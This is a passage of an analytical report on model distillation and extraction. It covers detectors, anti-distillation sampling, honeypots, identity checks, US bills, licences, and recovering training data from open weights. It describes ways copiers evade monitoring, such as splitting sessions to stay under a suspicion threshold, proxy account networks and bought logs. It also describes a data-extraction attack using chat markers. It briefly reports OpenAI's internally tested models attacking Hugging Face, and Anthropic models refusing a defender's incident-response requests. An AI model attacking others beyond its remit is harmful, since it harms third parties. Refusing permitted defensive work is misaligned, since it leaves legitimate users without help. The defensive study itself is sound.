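The Mahalanobis method caught more of the most diluted attacks, but it raised false alarms on one in seven windows of honest traffic. A provider with 3 million requests a day has 2,000 windows to check. MMD, with a false alarm rate of 0.3%, would raise about six false alarms a day, and the Mahalanobis method would raise 284.

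These results are for published attacks that were not designed to evade the detector. A copier who has seen some normal traffic could write queries that resemble it, and in the tests the most diluted attacks were harder to catch when their text was close to ordinary use. The false-alarm rate may also be higher in practice, because the legitimate test queries came from the same datasets as the queries used to set the threshold, whereas a real provider signs up new customers with new kinds of work. A law firm that joins a service used mostly by hospitals would shift the average without copying anything.

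Cross-account monitoring also has drawbacks for honest users. The provider has to keep and compare prompts that customers may consider confidential, and coworkers who share a network and a company card can look like a coordinated group.

These detection methods don't work against copiers who buy logs. According to Tom's Hardware, copiers have bought records of other people's conversations with American models, made through legitimate accounts. The questions came from real users, so the traffic contains nothing to detect. The provider is protected only by what it withheld from the original user, since a log can't contain a score or a trace that the user never received. This is a good reason to decide what the API returns before spending much on detection.

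### Altered answers for suspected copiers

A provider that suspects an account of extraction but isn't sure can leave it open and make its answers less useful for training. Wang and colleagues propose doing this by adding noise to output scores, and there are similar ideas for text.

Anti-distillation sampling changes how a model chooses its words. In its basic form, the provider picks each token v with a probability proportional to

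p(v) × exp(λ × h(v))

where p(v) is the model's normal probability and h(v) estimates how much a student would be harmed by learning from that token. The provider gets this estimate from a stand-in student of its own. The number λ sets the strength of the change. If two words have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and λ × h is 0 for the first and 1 for the second, the less likely word becomes the favourite, with a probability of about 0.64. The model should still reach the right answer, but by a route that teaches badly.

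If λ is too high, the text gets worse for everyone who reads it. Diao and colleagues aim for a lossless version, in which honest customers get answers as good as before. A copier who notices the change can discard the spoiled traces or go elsewhere, so *Hiding in Plain Sight* (Hartman, Jayaraman and colleagues, 2026) treats the risk of being noticed as part of the design problem. The method also needs a lot of text to hide the changes in, so it does little to protect a model that returns one word.

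*Let Them Steal* (Dai and Dong, 2026) proposes a honeypot that wastes a copier's queries on true but useless facts. It works against copiers who choose their next question from terms in the previous answer. When a session looks suspicious, the provider adds a sentence to each reply that mentions an obscure concept. For a medical model, this might be humoral pathology, the old theory that imbalances among bodily fluids cause disease. If the copier asks about it, the reply mentions more such concepts. The researchers built a network of 1,500 concepts for each of two fields. Each concept leads to three others, so the copier can keep asking questions for a long time without learning any current medicine.

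They tested the trap on GPT-4.1 in medicine, finance and law, using an 8-billion-parameter student and between 100 and 2,000 queries. The trap reduced the student's agreement with GPT-4.1 by 6.2% on average, without making answers to honest users less accurate. That reduction is modest, and a model worth copying without the trap would probably still be worth copying with it.

The rule for suspecting a session is also rather crude. Each query starts with a score of 0.20. It gains 0.15 if it has at least eight tokens and up to 0.15 for words such as "define" and "explain". It gains up to 0.35 more as the session uses up the number of queries the provider expects from a copier. The defence starts adding sentences when the score exceeds 0.6. With an expected 2,000 queries, a student revising for a medical exam could pass 0.6 after about 286 questions. A copier who divided the same 2,000 queries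 among ten sessions would reach only 0.57 in each. Dai and Dong acknowledge that splitting sessions delays the trap, and that the trap has less effect on copiers who don't base their next question on the last answer. The copier they consider also knows nothing about the defence.

Secretly altering answers is worst for honest customers who are wrongly suspected, because they may act on the subtly worse answers, whereas a blocked customer can complain. An odd sentence about medical history is harmless, but noise in a credit assessment could lead a lender to refuse someone a loan. Providers of medical, legal or financial models should block suspicious accounts or question their owners before considering altered answers.

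### Can a small provider do the same?

Extraction is probably rare on a small provider's API, and even an accurate detector then produces mostly false alarms. Assume that a detector catches 95% of extraction requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. The 0.1% is the limit that Anthropic claims, and the 95% is only an assumption. For every million requests, the result depends on how many are extraction:

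| Share of requests that are extraction | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 9,500 | 990 | 91% |
| 0.1% | 950 | 999 | 49% |
| 0.01% | 95 | 1,000 | 9% |

A frontier laboratory facing extraction campaigns of millions of exchanges may be near the top of this table. A small provider could easily be at the bottom, where ten of every eleven requests it blocked would be innocent. At five minutes per alarm, its staff would need about 91 hours to review the alarms in the last row.

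The provider can reduce the problem by counting alarms per account. At these rates, an honest account that sends 1,000 requests triggers one alarm on average, and a copier's account triggers 950. A rule that ignores accounts with fewer than 20 alarms would spare almost all honest customers. But the rule works only if false alarms are spread randomly across accounts, and a company that tests models' explanations of their answers might trigger the detector every day. The rule also fails if a copier spreads requests across enough accounts, as the operators in the July campaign against OpenAI did.

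The assumed 95% is also generous for the kind of copying a small provider should expect. A classifier can flag a request to reveal hidden reasoning because it looks odd by itself, but a request to sort a complaint looks the same whether or not the sender is copying the model.

Monitoring also has fixed costs. If a two-person team costs $300,000 a year, that is 0.03% of revenue for a company that earns $1 billion from its API and 30% for one that earns $1 million. Large providers can afford to turn customers away as well. Anthropic says it has refused trillions of tokens of paid traffic from suspicious networks. At Opus 5.5's prices, each trillion would have brought in between $4 million and $20 million.

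Liu and colleagues' detector is a more realistic option because it needs only past queries and a small open model, and they have published their code. Low traffic helps because a copier's requests make up a larger share of the total. If the complaint sorter normally handles 6,000 requests a day, a copier who adds 667 a day to collect 20,000 labels in a month makes up 10% of the total. At that share, the detector raised an alarm 94% of the time in tests. On a service with 60,000 requests a day, the same copier would make up about 1%, a smaller share than the researchers tested. At 1,500 requests a day, a false-alarm rate of 0.3% means about one false alarm a year. The firm would still have to work out which account caused an alarm, but with a few dozen customers that might take an afternoon.

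A firm that sells its model through a large cloud platform can leave the host to check payment details, enforce request limits and recognise account networks it has already seen on other services. But the host probably can't judge whether 20,000 credit assessments in a month are normal for a particular lender. Protection may also be weaker on a partner's platform than on the developer's own. After the July campaign, OpenAI said its next step was to protect partner-hosted versions of its models equally, so a small firm should ask its host what the monitoring covers and who receives the alarms.

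The large laboratories also share intelligence. OpenAI passes indicators of distillation campaigns to other model providers, and it gave its findings on the July campaign to the Frontier Model Forum and to government channels. A small firm that received a list of these indicators could block known reseller networks with very little effort. But the lists describe the people who attack frontier laboratories. The company most likely to copy the lender's model is a rival lender with a clean payment record and a real company name, which no shared list would include.

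RAND's *Countering Model Distillation* (2026) argues that technical measures alone are unlikely to change the incentives to distil, even if they raise the cost or reduce the quality of the copies. That is plausible for a frontier model, whose copy may be worth many millions. Competitors often have less to gain from copying a small provider's model. If a copy would earn a competitor $20,000, a few extra weeks of work and a real chance of a ban may be enough to deter the attempt.

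It makes sense for most small providers to start by dropping unused scores, keeping logs long enough to compare accounts, and running a simple traffic detector, since these steps cost almost nothing. Knowing who their customers are may help more than any of these steps, and it is easier for a firm with forty customers.

### Protecting the whole product line

The August 2026 research covered in The Indian Express' *Can an AI model's 'reasoning' be extracted?* showed that guarding only the flagship model isn't enough, because a provider's weaker models could reveal its hidden reasoning.

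Anthropic runs its extraction classifier on Sonnet 5.5, two Opus models and two Fable models, and plans to add it to any future model strong enough to attract distillers. It doesn't run the classifier on Haiku, its cheapest family. That makes sense if a copier could get only Haiku's own answers from it, but would be a mistake if Haiku could be used to read a stronger model's reasoning. Anthropic and OpenAI now both prevent older models with weaker protections from reading the reasoning of their newest ones, and the same barrier has to cover current small models.

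A provider must protect its product line as a whole, including old versions that a few customers still use and copies that run on partners' platforms. But it doesn't need to run its most expensive classifier on every model. It can cut the connections between models and then protect each one according to what its own answers are worth. Smaller firms face a simpler version of the same problem. If the lender sold a cheap quick check distilled from its full credit model, a rival who reached the query limit on one could continue on the other, so the limit should count queries to both.

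## Which models to offer through an API, and to whom

A developer can offer a model to anyone with a payment card, to any organisation that proves its identity and explains what it wants the model for, or to a few partners it has picked itself. It can also keep the model for its own staff. A lender that sells credit assessments to forty firms can know every customer by name, but a developer that opens a cheap assistant to the public can't, so its defences have to work against users it doesn't know.

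### Who can use the strongest models

One model can have several levels of access. When OpenAI presented GPT-6 Astra on 1 September 2026, it reserved the most advanced cyber features for a small group of "alpha testers", as Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model’s advanced cyber features*. Other customers would get Astra without those features. The alpha testers included the US government and companies in OpenAI's trusted-access programme for cybersecurity, but OpenAI declined to name them. It planned to admit more organisations through a programme called Daybreak Blue once it was confident that the features would help defenders without helping attackers too much.

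Anthropic sells one model with two levels of safeguards. The general public can use Claude Fable 5.1, while Claude Mythos 5.1, which has fewer restrictions, is only for approved users. Google also began with restricted access when it announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September.

Keeping a model in-house prevents customers from copying it, because they can't collect its answers, but it doesn't prevent every kind of harm. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing internally attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. One of them was an unreleased model that OpenAI has since deactivated.

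### Preventing misuse and preventing copying

OpenAI limited Astra's cyber features mainly to prevent misuse. A single working exploit can do harm, so the developer has to worry about every answer, whereas someone copying the model needs thousands of them. A limit of ten cyber questions a day per account would hinder copying but still give an attacker enough help to break into a company.

A developer can tell the two kinds of restriction apart by imagining that nobody could train a model on another model's answers. In that case, OpenAI would still want to keep Astra's cyber features away from criminals, but it would have no reason to forbid customers from training competing models on Astra's output, and much less reason to hide the model's reasoning. Identity checks and regional bans can serve both purposes, so a developer should decide which problem it has before adopting them.

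Restrictions on misuse often make copying harder too. Zhipu gave up on distilling Fable's cyber skills because of the model's safeguards, and Anthropic reported no attempts to distill Mythos 5. But measures against copying do little to prevent misuse. Removing output scores, for example, doesn't stop anyone from asking for an exploit.

Restrictions on misuse also affect defenders, because some requests that look like attacks come from people trying to fix a vulnerability. In one of OpenAI's cyber evaluations, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Forlini, Hugging Face asked Anthropic's models for help while responding to the July attack, but they refused, so it used an open Chinese model instead. A developer that restricts cyber skills therefore needs a way to approve defenders before an emergency.

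### What identity checks can do

An identity check makes each account more expensive to replace, helps the provider connect accounts that belong to the same owner, and identifies someone the provider can sue. But someone other than the person who passed the check may be using the account.

Copiers have exploited this weakness on a large scale. When Anthropic banned fraudulent accounts, new ones replaced them within hours, according to the law and policy site Just Security. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with unrelated ones. Grey-market "transfer stations" also let people use American models in countries the developers exclude, according to Tom's Hardware. A regional ban may therefore block honest users, such as students in Shanghai, more reliably than laboratories that can pay a reseller.

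Even so, recent delays suggest that the laboratories' defences are having some effect. Z.AI had planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November 2026. It missed that date partly because safeguards against distillation were becoming more effective, according to an unnamed source in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters report carried by The Business Times. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA, in *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), that these safeguards first affect post-training, when a laboratory improves an existing model's skills. This evidence is second-hand, and it doesn't separate the effects of identity checks from those of account bans and classifiers.

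The delay is also weak evidence against the prediction that blocked copiers will turn to small models. Anthropic doesn't run its extraction classifier on Haiku, so Z.AI could have used Haiku's answers to stay closer to its schedule if they were a good substitute for a flagship model's. Perhaps it tried and lost the accounts, but it may have found the small model's answers less useful.

### Contract terms

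Developers usually forbid adversarial distillation through their terms of use. American courts generally enforce online terms that a customer had a fair chance to read and clearly accepted. A developer therefore has a reasonable claim against a customer who agreed not to train a competing model and then trained one.

A breach-of-contract claim is much weaker against someone who never accepted the terms. A reseller that sells a log of conversations may have broken its contract with the developer, but the buyer never had one. Even when the copier is a known customer, the developer has to prove that the customer trained on its model's answers and show how much money the developer lost. It may then have to collect damages in another country. The copier could also argue that copyright law overrides a contractual ban on copying text that nobody holds copyright in.

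Contracts are therefore most useful to a provider with a few identified customers, preferably in its own country, and least useful against an anonymous account opened with a stolen card.

### What American law would change

Kratsios sent NSTM-4, the White House memo on distillation, to the heads of federal departments and agencies on 23 April 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum*). He promised the administration would work with AI companies to identify distillation campaigns, build defences and find ways to punish offenders (Associated Press, in Newsday). Because the memo is addressed to agencies, it puts no new duties on developers, and it names no companies (Defense One, 2026). By July a senior White House official had publicly accused Moonshot of distilling Fable (Johnson, 2026, *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling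 Anthropic’s Fable*).

The *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, which Representative Bill Huizenga introduced in the U.S. House on 15 April, would go further. The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms* describes the bill's target as "improper query-and-copy techniques", but the bill's own term is "model extraction attack".

As introduced, the bill has no minimum size or capability for the models it protects. It covers any closed model that an American owner offers under terms of use through an API or similar interface, so a hospital group's diagnostic model could qualify as easily as GPT-6 Astra. Extracting a model's capabilities without authorisation to build or improve another model counts as an attack if the copier does any of the following:

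- gets around access controls, identity checks or regional limits;
- uses fraudulent, misrepresented or unauthorised credentials;
- breaks terms that specifically prohibit using the model's outputs to train another model.

Officials could infer the copier's purpose from the volume and timing of queries, whether the queries focus on particular skills, and whether accounts coordinate. They could also consider whether the queries matched another model's development schedule. Training that complies with the owner's terms would not count as an attack.

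Under the bill, the State Department would publish a list of attackers. Other officials would vote on whether to add offenders to the Entity List, which restricts their access to American technology, and the president could block their property in the United States. These penalties apply only to foreign people and companies. A Toronto lender that copied an American rival's model could face them, but the bill does nothing about domestic competitors, who may be the most likely copiers of many specialised models.

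The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 43–0 after a session on 22 April, according to *AI Distillation Attacks* by IAPS, a think tank that wants stronger measures. In mid-November, *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) was still urging Congress to pass it. Unless both chambers pass the bill before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will control both chambers in the next Congress, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The committee's unanimous vote suggests that a new version could still find support.

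In October, two representatives, one from each party, proposed a milder measure, the AI Cyber Defense Act. The bill would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) write voluntary guidance on preventing distillation attacks from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. NIST would first have to define such an attack and distinguish it from ordinary sharing between open models (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*).

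None of these measures requires a developer to verify its API customers. The September advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI recommends, but does not require, detecting copying, altering responses to suspected copiers and sharing intelligence, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*. Huizenga's bill would make voluntary identity checks more useful, because a foreign copier who evaded one could face sanctions. Small developers could also benefit from this provision if their terms clearly prohibited unauthorised training.

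A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November involves customer checks, but it concerns computing power, and a firm that only sells a model's answers is not renting out chips. Exporters of advanced chips are supposed to keep records of how foreign data centres check their customers, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The aim is to find data centres that provide large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China and certain other places. VOA reports that some operators already providing such services need permission to continue after 17 February 2027.

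### Do anti-distillation rules protect incumbents?

China's Ministry of Commerce thinks the American campaign is meant to protect a monopoly. Its September statement accused some American AI companies of imposing "overly broad geographic restrictions" and other unfair terms, according to Global Times' *China rejects US claim of AI distillation*. The ministry also threatened firm but unspecified countermeasures if Washington used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese AI companies, The National Law Review reports, though it said it was willing to discuss AI with the American government. A small developer with no business in China probably has little to fear from this threat, but one that depends on Chinese customers or suppliers should watch what happens if the sanctions bill passes.

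The ministry has an interest in defending Chinese companies, but others have similar concerns about the bill. The main one, explained in the Taiwanese news report *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* (何, 2026), is that breaching a company's terms of use could lead to federal sanctions under the bill, even though these terms are private contracts that differ between companies and can change often.

A foreign start-up could sign up for an American developer's API under its real name, pay full price, and train a model on the answers. If the developer's terms prohibited this, the start-up could count as an attacker even though it deceived no one. The developer could enforce the ban against competitors but exempt its partners, which would give established companies considerable power over who can use a common training method.

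According to 何, one suggested change is to require both deliberate account fraud and systematic extraction. Other changes would have the government publish a summary of the evidence for each company it lists, and explicitly protect open-source development and safety research. In *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, Maldonado (2026) supports action against large-scale extraction but wants changes to avoid discouraging legitimate research.

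Critics also accuse the laboratories of hypocrisy, because media organisations and artists are suing them for training on their work without permission. If those lawsuits succeed, the laboratories should compensate the people whose work they used, but that would not excuse fraud committed to copy a model.

Supporters reply that copying itself distorts competition. Pat Harrigan, a sponsor of the October bill, told Johnson that rivals could stay six to twelve months behind American companies for 5 to 10% of the cost. They would then have less reason to pay for their own research. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that endorsed Huizenga's bill, argues that distillation also lets China get around controls on AI chips by copying American models instead of training its own. Huizenga's bill describes authorised distillation as a legitimate research method and would protect small American developers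 as well as large ones.

These are good arguments for penalising fraud, but weaker ones for penalising every breach of a company's terms. The narrower definition that 何 describes would still cover most of the conduct Anthropic alleged, which involved fake accounts and stolen credentials. It would also make it harder for a laboratory to use sanctions against an honest competitor.

### If cheap models become as exposed as flagships

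If Google's forecast comes true and copiers pursue small models as eagerly as they have pursued Opus, a developer could verify every customer, remove sensitive abilities, delay releases, or accept that some customers will copy its models.

Strict verification is easiest to justify when a provider has few customers. Suppose 10,000 people a month try to sign up for a cheap assistant, and an identity check makes 2,000 of them give up. If each of those 2,000 would have brought in $30 of profit, and checking the other 8,000 costs $2 each, the policy costs $76,000 a month, or $912,000 a year. If it also cuts the yearly chance of a damaging copy of the model from 10% to 5%, it pays for itself only when such a copy would cost the developer more than about $18 million.

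A specialised provider could spend $500 investigating each of its 40 customers, for a total of $20,000. If these checks reduced the risk of copying by the same five percentage points, they would be worthwhile whenever a copy would cost the firm more than $400,000. These figures are invented, but most of the difference between the two cases comes from the number of honest applicants the cheap assistant's provider would turn away.

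Many of those strangers would be students, researchers and people starting companies. Anthropic tightened its checks on educational and research accounts after the campaigns it described in February, so this group already bears some of the burden. Large providers can spread the cost of an identity system over many products, while a small competitor has to build or buy one for a single model. The small competitor also loses more customers if people are reluctant to send their passport to a company they've never heard of.

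A provider could compromise by checking identity only for accounts that exceed a certain volume, such as 1,000 requests a month. Most students could stay below that. A copier who wanted a million exchanges in a month would need 1,000 unverified accounts, but one who wanted the complaint sorter's 20,000 labels would need only 20. Volume-based checks therefore protect broad models better than narrow ones.

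Removing a sensitive ability protects against both misuse and copying, because a student model can't learn the ability from answers that don't contain it. The developer can leave the relevant material out when it distils a small model from its flagship, or train the small model to refuse. Leaving the material out is safer, since a jailbreak can get around refusals. But useful and dangerous abilities overlap. A model that can find bugs to fix them can also find them for an attacker, so removing that skill may make the model worse at programming.

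Delaying a model's release shortens the time during which a copy would be better than free models. In the earlier example with a seven-month lag, a three-month delay would cut that time from four months to one. But honest customers would lose three of the seven months in which the model is better than anything free, and another company might sell them a similar one in the meantime. Delay makes more sense for a dangerous feature, because defenders can use the time to fix vulnerabilities.

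Accepting copying can be a reasonable choice. The developer avoids the cost of checks, customers keep more privacy, and small firms can start using the model immediately. According to The Straits Times, AI companies already tolerate distillation for training smaller, less advanced systems. The risk is that a copier may undercut the developer, which is more serious when the model is the company's only product.

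### A small general assistant

For the assistant that drafts emails and summarises documents, the developer should keep open sign-up and accept some copying. A free model can already do the same work, so a copy adds almost nothing to what people can already do. Someone could remove the copy's safeguards and use it to write scam emails, but they could do the same with the free model without paying for distillation.

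The developer still needs ordinary protection against stolen cards and unpaid bills. It should also make sure the assistant can't read a stronger model's hidden reasoning. Requiring a passport or excluding whole countries to prevent copying would turn away many customers and protect very little.

If Google's forecast proves right and the developer sees from its logs that thousands of coordinated accounts are collecting the assistant's answers, it should find out what the people running them want. The assistant may be unusually good at something, such as a language that free models handle badly. That skill may deserve stronger protection, but finding it wouldn't justify the same checks on every cheap model.

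### A specialised model trained on private data

The lender should sell API access to its credit model only to identified organisations under signed contracts. A rival that copied the model could gain a skill that no free model offers, and the price of the answers may not deter copying.

Identity checks are not enough, because the model's natural customers are other lenders, and any of them could be a competitor with a genuine reason to buy credit assessments. The lender should therefore ask each customer how many loan applications it handles and limit the number of assessments accordingly. A firm that receives 500 applications a month has no obvious need for 20,000 assessments. If a customer wants to test the model on old applications, the lender can agree to a larger batch and examine the results with them.

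The contract should prohibit training on the assessments, cover affiliates and resellers, and let the lender investigate unusual use. These terms are easier to enforce against a named local company than against an anonymous account abroad. Researchers studying whether the model treats applicants fairly could have a separate agreement with a higher limit. Without one, the lender could use fear of copying as an excuse to avoid outside scrutiny.

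A copied credit model could still hurt people by wrongly refusing them loans, and a copied medical model could give bad diagnoses. These harms come mainly from using an untested copy for important decisions. Regulators of lending and medicine are better placed than the original developer to prevent that, because they can examine the company using the copy. Limits on the API mostly protect the developer's business.

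### A small sibling that inherited cyber skill

Suppose a laboratory distils a cheap coding model from its flagship and finds that the new model is also good at breaking into computer systems. Its low price is no reason to give it weak safeguards. Because the model is small, an attacker who extracted it could run many copies at once on inexpensive hardware. The attacker could also train away its refusals. *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (Washington Examiner, 2026) reports that NSTM-4 raises the same concern about distilled models in general.

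The laboratory should compare the sibling's cyber skill with that of the best open-weight model. Suppose the open model solves 50 of 100 hacking exercises. If the sibling solves 40, strict access rules would prevent little, because attackers can download something better. If the sibling solves 65, a copy could give attackers abilities they can't get for free, and the laboratory should treat its cyber skill as it would the flagship's.

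In the second case, the laboratory should sell two versions. The public version would still write and repair ordinary software, but the laboratory would remove as much offensive skill as it could without ruining the product. Verified defenders would get the full version, with closer monitoring. The laboratory should approve incident-response teams in advance, including small ones without a compliance department, to avoid leaving another company in Hugging Face's position.

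Before release, the laboratory can check whether the public version leaks the skill by training a student on, say, 20,000 of that version's coding answers and seeing how many more hacking exercises the student solves. At Haiku's prices, the answers would cost very little. If the student gets substantially better than the best open model, the laboratory should remove more of the skill or delay the public version until it has better safeguards.

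These restrictions are useful only for a time, because open-weight models keep getting better at cyber tasks. The laboratory should repeat the comparison whenever a strong open model appears. Once attackers can download an equally capable model, the restrictions will mostly inconvenience defenders, and the laboratory should relax them.

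## Open-weight models: what can still be extracted, and when to publish weights

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, most of the defences described so far stop working. Anyone can download an exact copy and run it on hardware where the developer can't see queries or close accounts. Users also get every output score and the full reasoning trace. Exposure for such a model therefore has to mean what people can get from it beyond what the developer meant to give away.

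### Training rivals on a public model's outputs

A developer can publish a model and still object when someone trains a competitor on the model's answers. Whether the developer has grounds to object depends on the licence, and terms differ even between versions of the same model.

| Model | Licence | Training another model on its outputs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | MIT | Allowed, and DeepSeek expressly mentioned distillation at release |
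| gpt-oss (2025) | Apache 2.0 | Allowed |
| Llama 2 (2023) | Meta's own | Forbidden, except to improve Llama 2 and models based on it |
| Llama 3.1 (2024) | Meta's own | Allowed, but a released student's name must begin with "Llama" |
| First Gemma models (2024) | Google's own | Allowed, but a student meant to perform like Gemma inherits its use restrictions |

MIT and Apache 2.0 are general software licences that put no conditions on outputs, so a developer that chooses one effectively gives up any objection to distillation. The custom licences keep some formal control, but they are hard to enforce. Anthropic could describe campaigns against Claude because the queries went through its servers. A copier who runs Llama on its own machines leaves Meta no such record, so Meta would have to rely on an admission, a leak or telltale patterns in the student model's output.

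The American company Thinking Machines Lab, led by Mira Murati, has released its first model, Inkling. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports that the company used data generated by open models, including Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese company Moonshot, in the final phase of training. The South China Morning Post's claim, mentioned earlier, was about "early training data". The two descriptions can both be right, because the final phase, post-training, began with supervised fine-tuning on these synthetic examples, according to the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka.

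Most of the computing power for post-training then went into reinforcement learning, in which Inkling made more than 30 million attempts at tasks. Kimi K2.5 may therefore have provided a useful starting point but little of the final skill, though this is a guess based on the order of training. Inkling's licence is Apache 2.0, as the programmer Simon Willison notes, so Moonshot is free to train its next model on Inkling's answers.

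### A private version of a public model

Many specialised models are public models that a company has trained further on its own data and sells through an API. Someone who wants to copy one can download the same public model, and then only needs to learn what the company changed.

That change can be small. Instead of adjusting every weight, companies often train an adapter, a compact set of extra numbers that modifies the base. For example, if one table in the model has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million weights. An adapter can represent the change to that table as the product of two thin tables, 4,096 × 16 and 16 × 4,096, which together hold 131,072 numbers, or 0.8% as many. A copier can train an adapter of the same size on the private model's answers. Training fewer numbers usually takes fewer examples, though no fixed rule gives the number of examples from the adapter's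 size.

The copier can also use the base model to choose its queries. If the base already puts 85% of complaints in the same category as the private version, only about 3,000 of 20,000 answers to random complaints will correct it. The copier can get more corrections from the same number of queries by asking mostly about complaints on which the base is unsure.

Some of what further training adds to a model is shallow. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) studies alignment, the training that turns a raw model into a helpful and safe assistant. Its method changes only the model's last layer, and this mostly captures a preference for certain stylistic words. A copier with the same base model could probably learn that part with little effort, but customers don't pay a lender or a hospital for its model's tone.

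Someone copying a private model may have to train in substantial new skills even if they start from a public model with the same base. Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base as GLM-5.2 and trained it in longer and more varied task environments, according to CNA's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests*. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 and held back the weights for about two weeks, so during that time it was a private version of a public model. Anthropic later gave both models 100 tasks that involved taking control of a vulnerable program. GLM-5.3 succeeded on 4% and GLM-5.2 on none, according to Kumari (2026), *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*. Someone trying to copy GLM-5.3 by starting from GLM-5.2 would have had to train that whole skill into it.

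Existing experiments don't isolate how much a shared base helps. In Tu and colleagues' chemistry study, the student scored a little higher after learning from a specialist built on its own base than from one built on another model, but the specialists also differed in other ways. A clean test would have two equally able students copy the same private model, with only one student sharing that model's base, and count the queries each needed.

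A company shouldn't count on keeping the identity of its base model secret in the meantime, because the model's licence may require disclosure. Meta's Llama 3.1 licence, for example, requires products that contain the model to display the words "Built with Llama".

### Recovering the training data

Published weights can also reveal some of the data used to train them. Language models first learn from plain text, and developers usually introduce the markers that separate a user's turn from the model's only in post-training. In *Extracting alignment data in open models*, Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) gave a model only the markers that open a user's turn and let it continue. The model wrote a question and answered it, and the result often closely resembled one of its post-training examples.

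They used OLMo 2, whose developer had published the training data, so they could check the model's output against it. They generated a million samples from the 13-billion-parameter version and looked for the nearest match to each among 939,000 examples from its supervised fine-tuning.

How much the model had memorised depends on what counts as a match. In one case it reproduced a maths question with the same correct answer but four different wrong options. Comparing the texts character by character gave a similarity of 0.70, below the usual memorisation threshold of 0.9. Comparing their meanings with an embedding model gave 0.99. The researchers estimate that character matching misses at least nine tenths of the extractable data.

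To test whether the extracted data was useful, they then trained the base version of OLMo 2 7B on about 930,000 extracted examples, after filtering them with Gemini 2.5. They compared the result with the same base model trained on the original data.

| Test | Original data | Extracted data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Varied reasoning problems (BBH) | 49.4 | 51.6 |
| Exam questions on many subjects (MMLU) | 61.2 | 60.5 |
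| School maths (GSM8K) | 73.8 | 78.5 |
| Competition maths (MATH) | 20.8 | 17.1 |
| Following precise instructions (IFE) | 66.2 | 50.3 |

Barbero and colleagues describe the results as comparable except for instruction following. That description is a little generous, because the competition maths score also fell by almost a fifth. Still, someone without the original dataset could recover most of its benefit.

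Their second experiment comes closer to copying a private version of a public base. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with reinforcement learning on 57,000 maths questions, extracted 100,000 new samples from the trained model, filtered them, and trained a fresh copy of the same base on 57,000 of those that remained. The new model did about as well as the first on four maths benchmarks. The researchers hadn't expected the questions to be so easy to recover, because reinforcement learning rewards good answers and doesn't directly train a model to repeat the question. But a different model trained this way reproduced some of its training questions word for word.

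An attacker needs to control the markers, which a hosted API normally inserts itself. Barbero and colleagues think an API customer might be able to imitate the markers, but they tested only open models. For now, the attack is mainly a risk for developers who publish their weights.

A close match in meaning also doesn't prove that a record leaked, since an embedding model might score two medical notes as nearly identical when they describe the same illness in different patients. The experiments are therefore better evidence that a rival can recover a dataset's usefulness than that it can recover a patient's name. The model was also more likely to reproduce examples that resembled text from earlier in its training, so unusual private records may be extracted less often.

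A developer can check this before release because it has both the model and the training data. It can generate 100,000 samples, find the nearest training example for each, and have someone search the closest pairs for names, account numbers and anything a competitor would pay for.

### If it will be copied anyway, why not publish?

Extraction gives developers an argument for publishing the weights of small models. Anyone can buy 20,000 answers from a cheap model for a few dollars, train another model on those answers, and publish it. A small provider may never notice. If the skill will become public anyway, withholding the weights barely slows people who would misuse the model, and it deprives honest users of a free one.

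But a model that can be copied won't necessarily be copied. Someone has to want it enough to do the work, and a commercial rival that succeeds has little reason to give the copy away. Most small general models aren't worth copying because free models are about as good. Publishing one of those does little harm for the same reason, and that would be true even if distillation were impossible.

If the model does offer something new, publishing its weights gives away more than extraction would. The best student model in chemistry closed about half of the gap to its teacher, whereas anyone who downloads the weights gets the teacher's full capability, even if they could never have distilled it.

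The developer can measure this difference by training its own student, as suggested for the coding model that solves 65 of 100 hacking exercises when the best open model solves 50. If the student solves 64, the argument for publishing nearly holds for this skill. If it solves 53, withholding the weights still protects most of the advantage, at least against a copier with the same budget.

Publication is also permanent. The owner of a hosted model can add a filter or switch the model off, but people who have downloaded weights can keep them. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai acknowledged before releasing GLM-5.3 that it wouldn't be able to control how people modified or used it. Someone who copies a model can also release the copy irreversibly, but the copy is usually weaker than the original.

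Waiting has value because the developer can still publish later. Suppose there is a 2% chance that early tests missed a dangerous skill. If releasing the model with that skill would cause $50 million of damage, and three more months of restricted use would reveal it, waiting saves $1 million on average. The delay is worthwhile if honest users lose less than that. Most of the saving disappears if another company will publish an equally capable model next month.

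### What happened with GLM-5.3

American laboratories kept their weights private, but Anthropic alleges that Z.ai used two of their models to improve GLM-5.3's cyber skills. If so, some of the closed models' ability is now in weights that anyone can download. At first, this seems to support the view that withholding weights is futile.

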